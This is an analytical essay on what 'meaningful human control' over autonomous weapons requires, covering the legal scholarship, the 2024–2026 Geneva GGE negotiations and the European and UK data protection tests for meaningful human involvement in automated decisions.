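Adam Cook, a lawyer in the US Air Force, doubts that anyone can draw a reliable line around defensive weapons. A system might respond to an attack by firing at the enemy's launchers instead of the incoming rockets, or might fire at launchers just before an "imminent" attack. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019) supports a requirement of meaningful human control but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" without further definition. The lawyers who review a weapon would assess three factors:

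- *Time*: how long the gap could be between the loss of direct human control and the weapon's last possible strike. Direct control means that an operator can still abort or divert the attack.
- *Geography*: the size of the area in which the weapon may strike, and what kind of area it is. Open sea scores better than a few crowded city blocks.
- *Discernment*: how carefully the weapon is likely to distinguish among possible targets, and among the circumstances around them, before it strikes.

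The reviewers would weigh the factors together, so a weapon that does badly on one or two must do well on the rest. An anti-personnel landmine can stay active for decades and cannot distinguish a soldier from a goat, so it would usually fail. An American air-to-air missile flies for a few minutes, stays within about 100 kilometers of its launch point and tracks a designated aircraft, so it would do well. An unmanned vessel then planned for hunting submarines would fall in between, because it might go without human contact for up to 90 days. Cook suggests its operators could improve the score by making it check in regularly, limiting its patrol area or narrowing its list of targets.

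A commander who launches a Harpy over land for several hours may satisfy the primer's components but would have more trouble with Cook's factors. An outsider can also easily check time and area against a weapon's specifications and the orders for its use, but it is harder to check how the factors were weighed. Cook sets no threshold for passing and admits that states would probably exploit the gray area, but replies that the proportionality rule is just as vague and that lawyers weigh competing factors all the time.

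Cook's factors measure the weapon, not the person approving its use. Suppose all four approvers send the same guided bomb to the same coordinates. The bomb is out of human control for a minute or two, can hit only one small area, and has middling discernment, as Cook rates weapons aimed at set coordinates. All four cases get the same score, probably a pass. The button-and-light operator has control in Cook's sense until pressing the button, because a person who could abort counts as in control whether or not they would ever have a reason to. The factors are useful for autonomous weapons, but a military could easily meet them while rubber-stamping every target its software recommended.

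### Hua's doubts about a minimum

Hua considers future weapons that learn from experience and concludes that it is "far from clear" whether the duty of constant care already implies some minimum of human control over them. The legal scholar David Akerson had argued that autonomy separates the military force that owes the duty from the ability to carry it out. Hua answers that the duty exists to spare civilians, so it requires human control only to the extent that such control helps spare them.

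Hua develops her standard from two earlier ones. Peter Margulies would have a weapon request human review in risky settings, such as cities, and always let a person override it, but no one would have to intervene if the weapon performed at least as well as a human would. Alan Schuller would not require even the override, provided that the operator can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with IHL. Hua accepts reasonable predictability as the minimum, but adds that if a weapon can do better, its designers must ensure that it does. She calls for "(feasible) optimal predictability, but at least reasonable predictability". This standard sets a minimum for the weapon's conduct but none for the human's role in it.

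She describes cases in which the duty might require limiting human interference with the machine. In what she calls "reverse automation bias", a supervisor might reject an unfamiliar target in favor of one that looks more lawful and cause more harm to civilians. In effect, she extends the logic of Crootof's interpretive floor. A rule requiring human approval would fall below that floor if the approval made an attack more dangerous for civilians.

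By Hua's standard, an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is no problem if the system behind the light is predictable enough. The officer with 20 seconds and the one who sees only a summary matter only to the extent that their presence changes how many civilians die. The officer who cannot refuse might have saved a school if allowed to, so if such cases are common, the arrangement performs worse than it feasibly could. Hua recommends testing each weapon with different operators, because a system that is reliable by itself can become unreliable when its operator trusts it too much or too little. Such tests would also expose a rubber stamp, although she proposes them for another reason.

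Her argument depends on being able to say what the best outcome is. She takes as her model AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go better than any human, but everyone agrees on who has won a game of Go. Miller similarly contrasts chess, which has a fixed board and precise rules, with war, whose governing principles are contestable and change over time. Before a machine can minimize excessive harm to civilians, somebody has to decide how much harm is excessive for a given military gain. That decision is still necessary if the machine is more capable, and a weapon could be very predictable even if the state had decided badly.

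*Meaningful Human Command (2026)* also objects to control requirements and would replace "control" with "command". It describes deploying autonomous systems and then limiting their capacity in order to meet such requirements as seemingly paradoxical. But people routinely accept limits on useful machines, and a speed limit does not make buying a fast car paradoxical. Whether a given limit saves enough lives to justify the lost capability is the more important question, and it is an empirical one, as Margulies said of human review.

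### Tracking and tracing

The Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from theories of free will. Philosophers have long asked when people control their own actions well enough to be responsible for them. One influential answer, from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, is that a person's decision must respond to reasons and come from a process that is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this into two conditions, both of which a system must meet to be under meaningful human control:

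- *Tracking*: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Their fuller wording requires the system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to moral reasons, so a declaration should not be enough. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that "system" covers the machine and the people and institutions around it. He adds that tracing requires someone who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it, so simply naming a person does not count. The Uber safety driver in Arizona would qualify only if she had the right training and the car was built so that she could act on her responsibility.

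Tracking suits the problem of rubber stamps because it concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different, such as whether the strike would have gone ahead if the building had been a school.

In *the officer who cannot refuse*, the attack would have gone ahead even though somebody in the system recognized a decisive reason against it. This failure is clearer under tracking than under the other standards, because tracking covers the whole organization and not just her state of mind. Tracing fails too if she is the person it leads to, since she cannot act on her responsibility. Tracking also fails in *the officer who sees only a summary*, because the system would not respond to a real school bus. In *20 seconds and a full file*, the result depends on whether the officer would have noticed a school in the file, which an examiner could test by putting one there.

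*The button-and-light operator* might, surprisingly, satisfy both conditions if the light came on only for lawful targets, went out when a bus drove past, and had a designer who understood it and accepted responsibility for it. The operator's press would still be nominal, but the system would be under meaningful human control because the judgement happened earlier. Anyone who thinks a person must judge each attack will consider this too lenient. The tracking condition would not be met with the crude heat sensor in Article 36's example, which might mistake a school bus for a tank.

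Recent work has found it difficult to settle whose reasons count and to measure whether the conditions are met. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI (2026)* points out that a system can follow nearby reasons perfectly, such as an operator's immediate instructions, while failing to follow more distant ones, such as the purpose or the law behind them. The paper also reports the argument that the reasons must justify an action, not just motivate the people in charge. A targeting system built for commanders who want more strikes per day might track their wishes closely without being under meaningful control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* tries to make the conditions measurable with a weighted score. It uses how well a state can understand and predict a weapon to represent tracking, and the ability to audit the weapon to represent tracing. But a state can understand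 and predict a weapon that fires even when there are good reasons not to, so the score measures only part of tracking.

Kozlovski raises the other difficulty, which is that relevant reasons do not always point to one best action. Two conscientious commanders could know everything about a target, weigh a military gain against the risk to a family next door, and disagree without either being wrong. An examiner then has no correct answer to compare with the system's output, so it is hard to tell whether the system tracked the reasons. Tests with planted errors have the same problem. They work well when software has labeled a school as a barracks, but badly when the target is a real barracks with a school across the road.

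## Replacement adjectives and the text negotiated in Geneva

Most scholars have kept the word "meaningful" and argued over what standard it sets, but some governments and critics would rather replace it. A replacement is useful if it excludes nominal approvals that "meaningful" allows, or makes them easier to detect. In Geneva, the GGE chose a different adjective and listed practical measures under it, then dropped the adjective and kept most of the measures.

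### "Appropriate" levels of judgment

The main rival to "meaningful human control" is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires the American military to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment. The directive dates from November 2012, five months before Article 36 published "meaningful human control". The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, and the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) still cites that version.

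American officials say the word is flexible on purpose because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the kind of fighting and the function. They add that judgement does not require manual control, and that people can exercise it when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

This flexibility makes "appropriate" easier to satisfy on paper than "meaningful". If control must be meaningful, having only 20 seconds helps to explain why the officer with the full file had none. But a commander can say that 20 seconds was appropriate because the enemy was moving fast. The directive's wording is also about what a design *allows*. Software that lets an officer open the full file allows judgement, even if the officer never has time to open it.

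The directive is stronger on procedure. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and Scharre (2023) notes in an annotated edition that the revision set up a structure to support these reviews. But semi-autonomous weapons, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes as engaging only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected, are exempt from the senior review. They include weapons whose software finds and ranks targets, if the operator keeps control over the selection. An officer who accepts every target on a list has formally selected each one. This approval step can therefore exempt a weapon from the stricter review, and the directive contains no test of whether the officer was really choosing.

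In 2016, Article 36 explained why it preferred "meaningful". The group wanted a broad, general word, whereas "appropriate" depends on context. It also wanted a word based on a principle, whereas "effective" and "sufficient" depend on the outcome. Finally, it thought "meaningful" suggested human meaning rather than an administrative or technical procedure.

The example of the 20-second officer supports the worry about context. The worry about outcomes is also sound, because if the light in the button-and-light example came on only for lawful targets, someone could call the operator's control effective. The last reason is weaker, since a ministry can print "meaningful" on a form as easily as any other word. In defense of "appropriate", saying that missile defense calls for less judgement is more candid than insisting that a ship's crew has meaningful control over every shot.

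### "Mindful" control and "meaningful human deliberation"

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, argues that "meaningful" is too passive and too vague. A military might have a kill switch and a responsible chain of command without requiring anyone to think at the moment of attack. He proposes "mindful human control", under which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and pays attention to the wider context as well as the screen.

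Part of Holland Michel's case rests on metacognition, a person's awareness of their own state of mind. A metacognitive officer notices when they are too tired or lack the information to decide well, and considers whether prejudice about a type of target is affecting the decision. Holland Michel cites research suggesting that heavy use of AI weakens this ability. A weapon's interface could counteract this by making users check other sources for civilians near the target before it accepts their approval.

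"Mindful" excludes the first two of the four imaginary approvers. The button-and-light operator has no context to attend to, and the officer with 20 seconds has too little time, since Holland Michel considers it "impossible to rush a mindful act". The officer who sees only the machine's summary might do better than before if she notices that something is missing and can ask for it. The officer who cannot refuse fully meets the standard, because she gives the file her full attention even though she has to sign it.

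"Mindful" is also harder to check than the word it would replace. It describes a mental state, although Holland Michel calls mindfulness a "measurable" bar, and a government could meet the requirement by adding a box for officers to tick, confirming that they were attentive. His suggestion for investigators is better. After an incident, they would ask whether the user was attentive and whether the user trusted the AI uncritically, then compare the answers with a reasonable standard. Someone other than the officer could apply that standard, but usually only after a strike has gone wrong. An examiner could test the forced cross-check beforehand, without relying on the word "mindful", by seeing whether the software requires a second source and whether officers look at it.

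Holland Michel reports that Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute calls for "meaningful human deliberation", to make human reasoning non-negotiable in decisions to use force. Replacing "control" with "deliberation" helps, because some people would call pressing a button when a light comes on control, but it is not deliberation. However, "meaningful" still doesn't specify how much deliberation is enough, and a military could offer the minutes of a meeting as evidence that there was enough. People can also deliberate about a strike they cannot stop, so an officer with no power to refuse would again meet the standard. Holland Michel makes a related point when he says that his own phrase keeps the essential idea of control.

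Both proposals fit planned strikes better than missile defense, where a crew has time to be mindful only when it decides to switch the system on. Critics would then have to argue about which decision must be mindful. Holland Michel accepts that it may be too late to change the vocabulary and would settle for using mindfulness to judge whether control is meaningful.

### "Context-appropriate" and the measures under it

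Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, had the group work on a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as states commented on it. The version of November 2024 used the adjective strictly. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it would have prohibited systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. Thirteen months later, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems) said only that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law. The adjective had the weakness Article 36 saw in "appropriate", since it made the requirement depend on circumstances that each state would assess for itself. But the draft went on to list measures by which states "should" ensure such control:

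| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What an outsider could check | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A human assesses legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command | Whether someone signed an assessment | Whether the signer judged anything |
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | The limits in the orders and the software | How generous the limits may be |
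| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | How the software behaves in tests | What counts as significant, and whether one click is enough |
| Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself | Whether the mechanism works in a trial | Whether anyone is watching and would use it |
| A defined perimeter, and military objects only | The boundary set before launch | Whether an object is still military when the weapon strikes |

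The limits on a weapon's operation are the easiest to check, because an investigator with access to the orders can compare those orders with what the weapon did, without knowing what anyone was thinking. But the draft sets no numerical limits. A weapon allowed one engagement within a square kilometer over ten minutes complies, and so might one allowed 100 engagements across 1,000 square kilometers over a day. During the final negotiations, an ICRC delegate acknowledged that the measures set no thresholds for area or time, and offered this as a reason not to weaken them further (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript).

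The provision on deactivation joins its options with "and/or", so a weapon that destroys itself when it runs out of fuel could satisfy it even if nobody could stop the weapon earlier. The provision on mission parameters requires human intervention, but the draft doesn't define the term. If a weapon's software prompted a person to approve doubling its search area, that person might do so as automatically as the button-and-light operator approves a shot.

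The requirement for a human legal assessment comes closest to addressing rubber stamps, but it is also the hardest to verify. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari points out that it could mean either that a person must carry out the whole assessment, or only that a person must be responsible for it while the machine does some of the work. He thinks only the second reading is tenable. A person can decide before launch that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the object on the sensor must later be identified as a launcher and not an ice-cream van. A weapon that finds its own targets has to make that identification itself. He argues that reserving every legal determination to humans would make all such weapons unlawful, which the states drafting the text did not intend.

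The ICRC holds that people must make these assessments before they activate the weapon, and must be satisfied that every strike it might carry out would be lawful. Sari objects that there is no particular target to assess at that point. This is a real difficulty for wide searches, but the ICRC's view does help define the missing thresholds, because the limits would have to be narrow enough for a person to vouch for the lawfulness of every strike they permit. Few commanders could honestly do that for 100 engagements across 1,000 square kilometers. On Sari's reading, the person could contribute quite little as long as the machine verified its targets well.

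Under other provisions of the draft, states should train operators, give them understandable displays, test weapons in realistic simulations, and prevent or mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". These provisions address the four approvers' problems more directly than the limits on area do. None mentions how much time an operator has or what happens to one who refuses.

### A click that takes a weapon outside the rules

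The December draft may not cover any of the weapons that the four imaginary approvers oversee. It applies to weapons that can identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human operator". A weapon might identify and select a target, then wait for a person to click before engaging it. If the click counts as intervention, the weapon is not a LAWS, and the draft's limits on area and provision on automation bias do not apply to it. A manufacturer could then avoid these restrictions by adding an "approve" button, even if the human approval was only nominal.

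An earlier draft, from July 2024, expressly covered systems that needed only "nominal human input", so a developer could not have escaped the definition by adding a token approval click. By December 2025 that clause was gone. The draft still specified that a weapon remains a LAWS if a person has merely set its target parameters, but that provision covers people who act before launch, not someone who approves each shot.

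A lawyer could still argue that a click made without thought is not "intervention", which is reasonable, since a wire could do the same job. The other side could answer that states considered a clause saying so and did not keep it.

Sari thinks part of the problem is that the definition uses three verbs, "identify", "select" and "engage". A small human contribution to any one of these functions might be enough to take a weapon outside the definition. The GGE dropped "identify" in May 2025 but restored it in December. Sari would define a LAWS as a system that selects and engages targets, and treat identification as part of selection. A developer could then no longer avoid the definition by having someone confirm an identification, but could still avoid it by having someone click before the weapon fires.

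The definition changed again in the group's last week. On 4 September 2026, a few hours before the group adopted its report, the Chair recorded an understanding of the paragraph (United Nations transcript). The wording now covered any system that "is capable of" working as described, and states had rejected proposals to consider a weapon's purpose or primary function. This closes part of the loophole, because Patriot has an automatic mode and so could count as a LAWS even while its crew approves each launch. To avoid the rules, a manufacturer would have to build a weapon that cannot fire without an operator's click.

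But the paragraph also had an exclusion. The Chair said it covers groups of targets that the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined, such as a particular formation. A category, such as "tanks", is not enough. Ireland called an earlier version of the exclusion a "loophole" (United Nations transcript) because an operator's knowledge of a target gets worse the longer a weapon flies and the further it travels. Brazil proposed referring to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", to make clear that a person had determined each one.

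The adopted wording seems to partly reflect Brazil's proposal. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the outcome, says the exclusion applies when the people planning or carrying out an attack decide both the specific target and its timing. This helps with a weapon that searches for hours after launch but not with rubber stamps, because an officer who clicks "approve" on a name from a list has, on paper, decided both target and timing.

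The exclusion also raises again the question of how people use a weapon. In a statement to the group, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the American delegation gave the example of a missile that can recognize tanks. If an operator fires it at a particular tank, American policy classes it as semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to search an area for tanks, the same missile is autonomous. The distinction is sensible if the operator chose the tank, but if software chose it and the operator agreed without looking, the classification depends on an approval that may involve no judgment.

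### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

States removed the adjective in stages. The Chair's draft of June 2026 still required the amount of human judgement and control to be "appropriate" to the weapon and its operating setting, according to the Lieber Institute. States had often complained that the idea was vague. The draft final report of July required "human judgement and control" without an adjective. (The requirement's paragraph number also changed, from 12 in June to 36 in July and 35 by 3 September.) On 1 September, campaigners held a side event in Geneva with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to a list from UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office.

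That week the Chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate supported the change (United Nations transcript), because "human judgment and control" could be read as ongoing human control over the weapon. Norway and others objected, and Pakistan's delegate warned that "control" without "human" before it might suggest that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) likewise recommended attaching "human" to both nouns. It focused mostly on keeping the measures, and did not recommend adding "meaningful" or any other adjective.

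A more important dispute concerned the Chair's next sentence, which allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the attack would comply with IHL, based on its expected effects. Nigeria wanted to make clear that this did not permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement". Bangladesh worried that human involvement might become "merely remote or procedural".

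Pakistan's delegate explained that the word "provided" makes the determination sufficient. A state could meet the requirement by determining in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could do little to limit the weapon afterwards. The determination would then replace control. An officer's signature could also replace control when approval is nominal, although Pakistan was speaking about control over weapons, not about how officers approve attacks.

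Ireland proposed that people must also retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement while the system operates. This is the closest the September debate came to helping the officer who cannot refuse, because she has made the required judgement but has no capacity to act on it. However, the delegates were probably thinking of weapons that nobody can recall, and a superior who overrules her would say that the organization as a whole still had that capacity. Even so, an outsider can check whether people had the capacity to act more easily than what was in their minds.

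Singapore replied that an air defense system has only seconds to respond, so a person could not intervene meaningfully during its operation. Norway answered that the wording would not require constant control. People would have to be able to apply a judgement to the weapon only at the moment when the law requires that judgement. Finland later objected that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway's reading seems to meet that objection too, since the law does not require a judgement about a missile that has already reached its target.

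Ukraine's delegate said that leaving control and judgment partly undefined could be a "deliberate strategy", but that states should choose it aware of the risk that some would exploit it. Ukraine therefore supported keeping concrete criteria in the text.

### Whether the measures are requirements or examples

If the text has no adjective, the measures have to specify what control is required, and states disagreed about how binding they were. The ICRC insisted that all of them are necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details vary. Its delegate observed that two of them already contained the word "can", so users must be able to limit or deactivate a weapon but need not do so. Israel wanted to introduce the measures with "can include, where appropriate". Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations. Norway praised the Chair's opening words because they made the measures neither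 mandatory nor optional. This ambiguity helps a negotiation, but it lets a state that ignores a measure deny having broken a rule.

The limit on the number of engagements was a short measure, but it mattered for preventing nominal approval. The Chair had proposed deleting it, which Denmark welcomed, while Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted it restored. Norway said that limiting how many times a weapon can strike before someone has to reauthorize it is "a very practical way" to keep the results in line with human judgement. Such a limit is also easy to audit. It was the closest the text came to Article 36's original demand for control over individual attacks, but it is not among the adopted measures that 日本時事新聞 lists.

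The Chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September and took the disputed paragraphs into informal talks that evening. He had already deleted one paragraph, which Austria said dealt with manufacturing and other issues. He deleted it because some delegations rejected the treaty word "shall" and a weaker word might have diluted existing obligations (United Nations transcript). Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward.

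### What the adopted report requires

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on Friday 4 September. The report uses no adjective to qualify the human role. According to the Chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, it requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and includes measures for doing so. 日本時事新聞 reports that these measures include a responsible human chain of command, appropriate limits on the operation's scale, target types, duration and area, and the ability to stop or disable the weapon where possible. The report also calls for steps against automation bias and bias in data or AI models, and specifies that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

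Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that, in its understanding, references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control (United Nations transcript). It added that the text created no legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

If Türkiye is right, the phrase adds no new grounds for challenging an empty approval. Critics can still rely on the existing duty to verify targets, but the attacker is the first to interpret that duty. Russia was more explicit about self-assessment. After the report was adopted, the Russian delegate said that human control is important for compliance with IHL and that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves.

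The ICRC agrees with Türkiye that the idea is not new but draws a different conclusion. Its delegate said IHL already requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, so measures that make this possible are necessary. In the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August about the July draft, "meaningful" describes a result rather than a requirement. Testing a weapon in realistic and varied conditions, and ensuring that it is adequately predictable and reliable, are "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". This is a better use of the word, because tests can show that a claim about a weapon's reliability is false. It helps less with a human approver, whose control can be empty even if the weapon is perfectly predictable.

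The ICRC also wanted rules that depend less on anyone's judgement. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and another would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The second rule would exclude a bus, which may carry troops in the morning and civilians by the afternoon. The Chair's earlier drafts had included this limit. An investigator could check whether a weapon's target list contains people or buses without asking how carefully anyone approved it.

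States did not adopt either rule. After the September session, according to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that the group had only confirmed general principles of IHL without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was missing from the final text. Austria blamed a few delegations for "last minute" changes to a text that had taken three years, but still considered the result a solid basis for negotiation.

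Human Rights Watch had some reason to care more about the measures than about the adjective. An outsider can check a time limit, while "context-appropriate" mostly leaves a state to judge the context for itself. But without a qualifier, the text has the same problem that Article 36 found in the British minister's 2013 promise, which is that almost any weapon is under human control in some sense. That leaves the measures to rule out the worst arrangements, and they concern the weapon far more than the person approving its use.

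### The Review Conference

In November 2026 the CCW's parties had to decide what to do with the report. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on them to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against. The Assembly can decide by majority, but the CCW conference needed consensus.

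Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, proposed drafting a new protocol within a year, with 25 days of meetings. The United States argued for a non-binding document and proposed finishing a first version by the end of 2029. It said states could revise such a document easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. According to the Swissinfo report that Ziegler reproduces, nearly 100 countries spoke in favor of negotiating a binding ban, and the United States was among those opposed.

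The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. It endorsed the September text and gave the GGE a new mandate to draft a document, "without prejudging its nature", on how IHL applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. The decision does not include the word "negotiate". The group will meet for ten days a year and work by consensus. It is due to report in 2028 and recommend whether the document should become a binding protocol. The previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, so drafting the instrument itself is a small step forward.

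Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC spoke of a missed opportunity. AFP reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to accept a binding agreement.

Drafting begins on 1 March 2027. The initial text has no adjective, and the Chair called its definition a working one. A delegation could propose restoring the clause on nominal human input, but any other party could block the proposal.

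## How data protection law tests for "meaningful" human involvement

The Geneva negotiators ended up with no adjective for human control, but European data protection law has kept "meaningful", and regulators and courts have had to decide whether particular people's involvement met that standard. Their cases concern loans and jobs rather than strikes. The comparison is still useful because the law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, which gives organizations a reason to add a person at the end of the process who approves everything.

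### Article 22 and the token human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as William Fry quotes it, gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. If "solely" is read literally, a single click by an employee would take a decision outside the article, much as a click can take a weapon outside the Geneva definition.

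European regulators rejected that reading before the regulation took effect. Their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, addressed it in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). An organisation cannot avoid the prohibition by fabricating human involvement. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* gives the example of employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added.

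"Competence" and "thoroughly" need as much explanation as "informed" and "sufficient", so the wording of this guidance is open to the same objection as the primer's three components. But a company that calls its reviews meaningful may have to defend that claim in court.

### The Uber drivers

Uber used software to look for signs of fraud among its drivers, and a specialized team in Kraków reviewed the alerts. The company could permanently deactivate an account only if two team members agreed. Four drivers who had lost their accounts argued that the decisions were still solely automated.

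The Amsterdam District Court disagreed in March 2021, in one of three judgments on ride-hailing companies that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) discuss. Uber told the court that the team investigated each alert using internal protocols and its own experience. According to De Clercq, the court concluded from this explanation that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or asked for their side. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whose cases the team had settled after talking to them (WageIndicator's *April 2023*). Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear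 either. The court found nothing to show that their work was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in TaxiPoint). The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview with that driver before the deactivation, which made real human intervention plausible enough.

Both courts considered the same Uber procedure. The first accepted a description of it, while the second asked what the procedure had contributed in these particular cases. Militaries usually offer a description of their procedure, as Uber did in 2021. The Israeli military did so in its reply to the report on Lavender.

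However, the appeal court did not find out what the reviewers had actually done. They may have studied every file and kept poor records. A company could also fairly easily stage an interview by phoning each driver, listening for five minutes and carrying on as planned. Still, even a short interview can bring in information that the software did not have, and such information helped the staff of the child-abuse hotline resist wrong scores.

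A much larger case against Uber is less informative about rubber stamps, because nobody had to decide whether a reviewer's work was token. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, explains that the decision rests on the "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, or blocked drivers with low ratings. Uber has appealed, and EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that there is no final judicial decision yet.

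### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on another way of using a human to disguise an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decisions.

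In case C-634/21 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

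If the same reasoning applied to weapons, software that marks a man as a militant would have made the decision whenever officers nearly always follow it, even if they approve the result. This test is more practical than asking what an officer was thinking, because anyone with the records can count how often officers departed from the software's advice. But the count must be interpreted carefully, because officers should follow a good system most of the time, and neither "strongly" nor "meaningful" has a set threshold.

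### A statute that uses the word

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful" and only requires people applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. A minister can make regulations stating that particular arrangements do or do not count, subject to Parliament's approval. A minister could use that power to set clear criteria or to declare the government's own approvals meaningful.

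The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. Companies can now fully automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Companies therefore have less reason to add a token human, but they still have some, because the safeguards are not required when a human's involvement counts as meaningful.

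The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft criteria in March. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
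- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision before it takes effect, and the organization should record how. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. On that reasoning, the Israeli army's check of several hundred of Lavender's choices could not replace review of the rest. The draft also says that designing or building a system does not count, which rules out the position of Crootof's imaginary State Z that writing the program is enough control.

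Of the four imaginary approvers, the officer who cannot refuse fails for lack of authority, and the button-and-light operator fails almost every criterion. It is less clear whether the officer with 20 seconds fails. None of the five criteria mentions time, so a critic would have to argue that she could not have taken the file into account that quickly.

Data Protection Report (2019) records some sharper earlier advice from the regulator, the ICO. Reviewers must be confident that they will not be penalized for overriding the system. Organizations should also watch for reviewers who routinely agree with it and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs, because the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. This deals fairly well with the problem that others cannot observe a reviewer's thinking, since a reviewer who frequently agrees with the system needs evidence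 of having assessed its outputs.

An impact assessment published in May found evidence that organizations apply these rules inconsistently (ICO, 2026). A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In November, *AdTech 3.0* (Information Commission's Office, 2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

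The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services, the agencies whose work is closest to targeting. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The button-and-light operator has that opportunity, since he or she could leave the button alone. Nominal approval therefore passes this test, although it fails the other test in the same section of the Act.

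### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, like the Pentagon's directive, is mainly about what a system's design allows people to do. It requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

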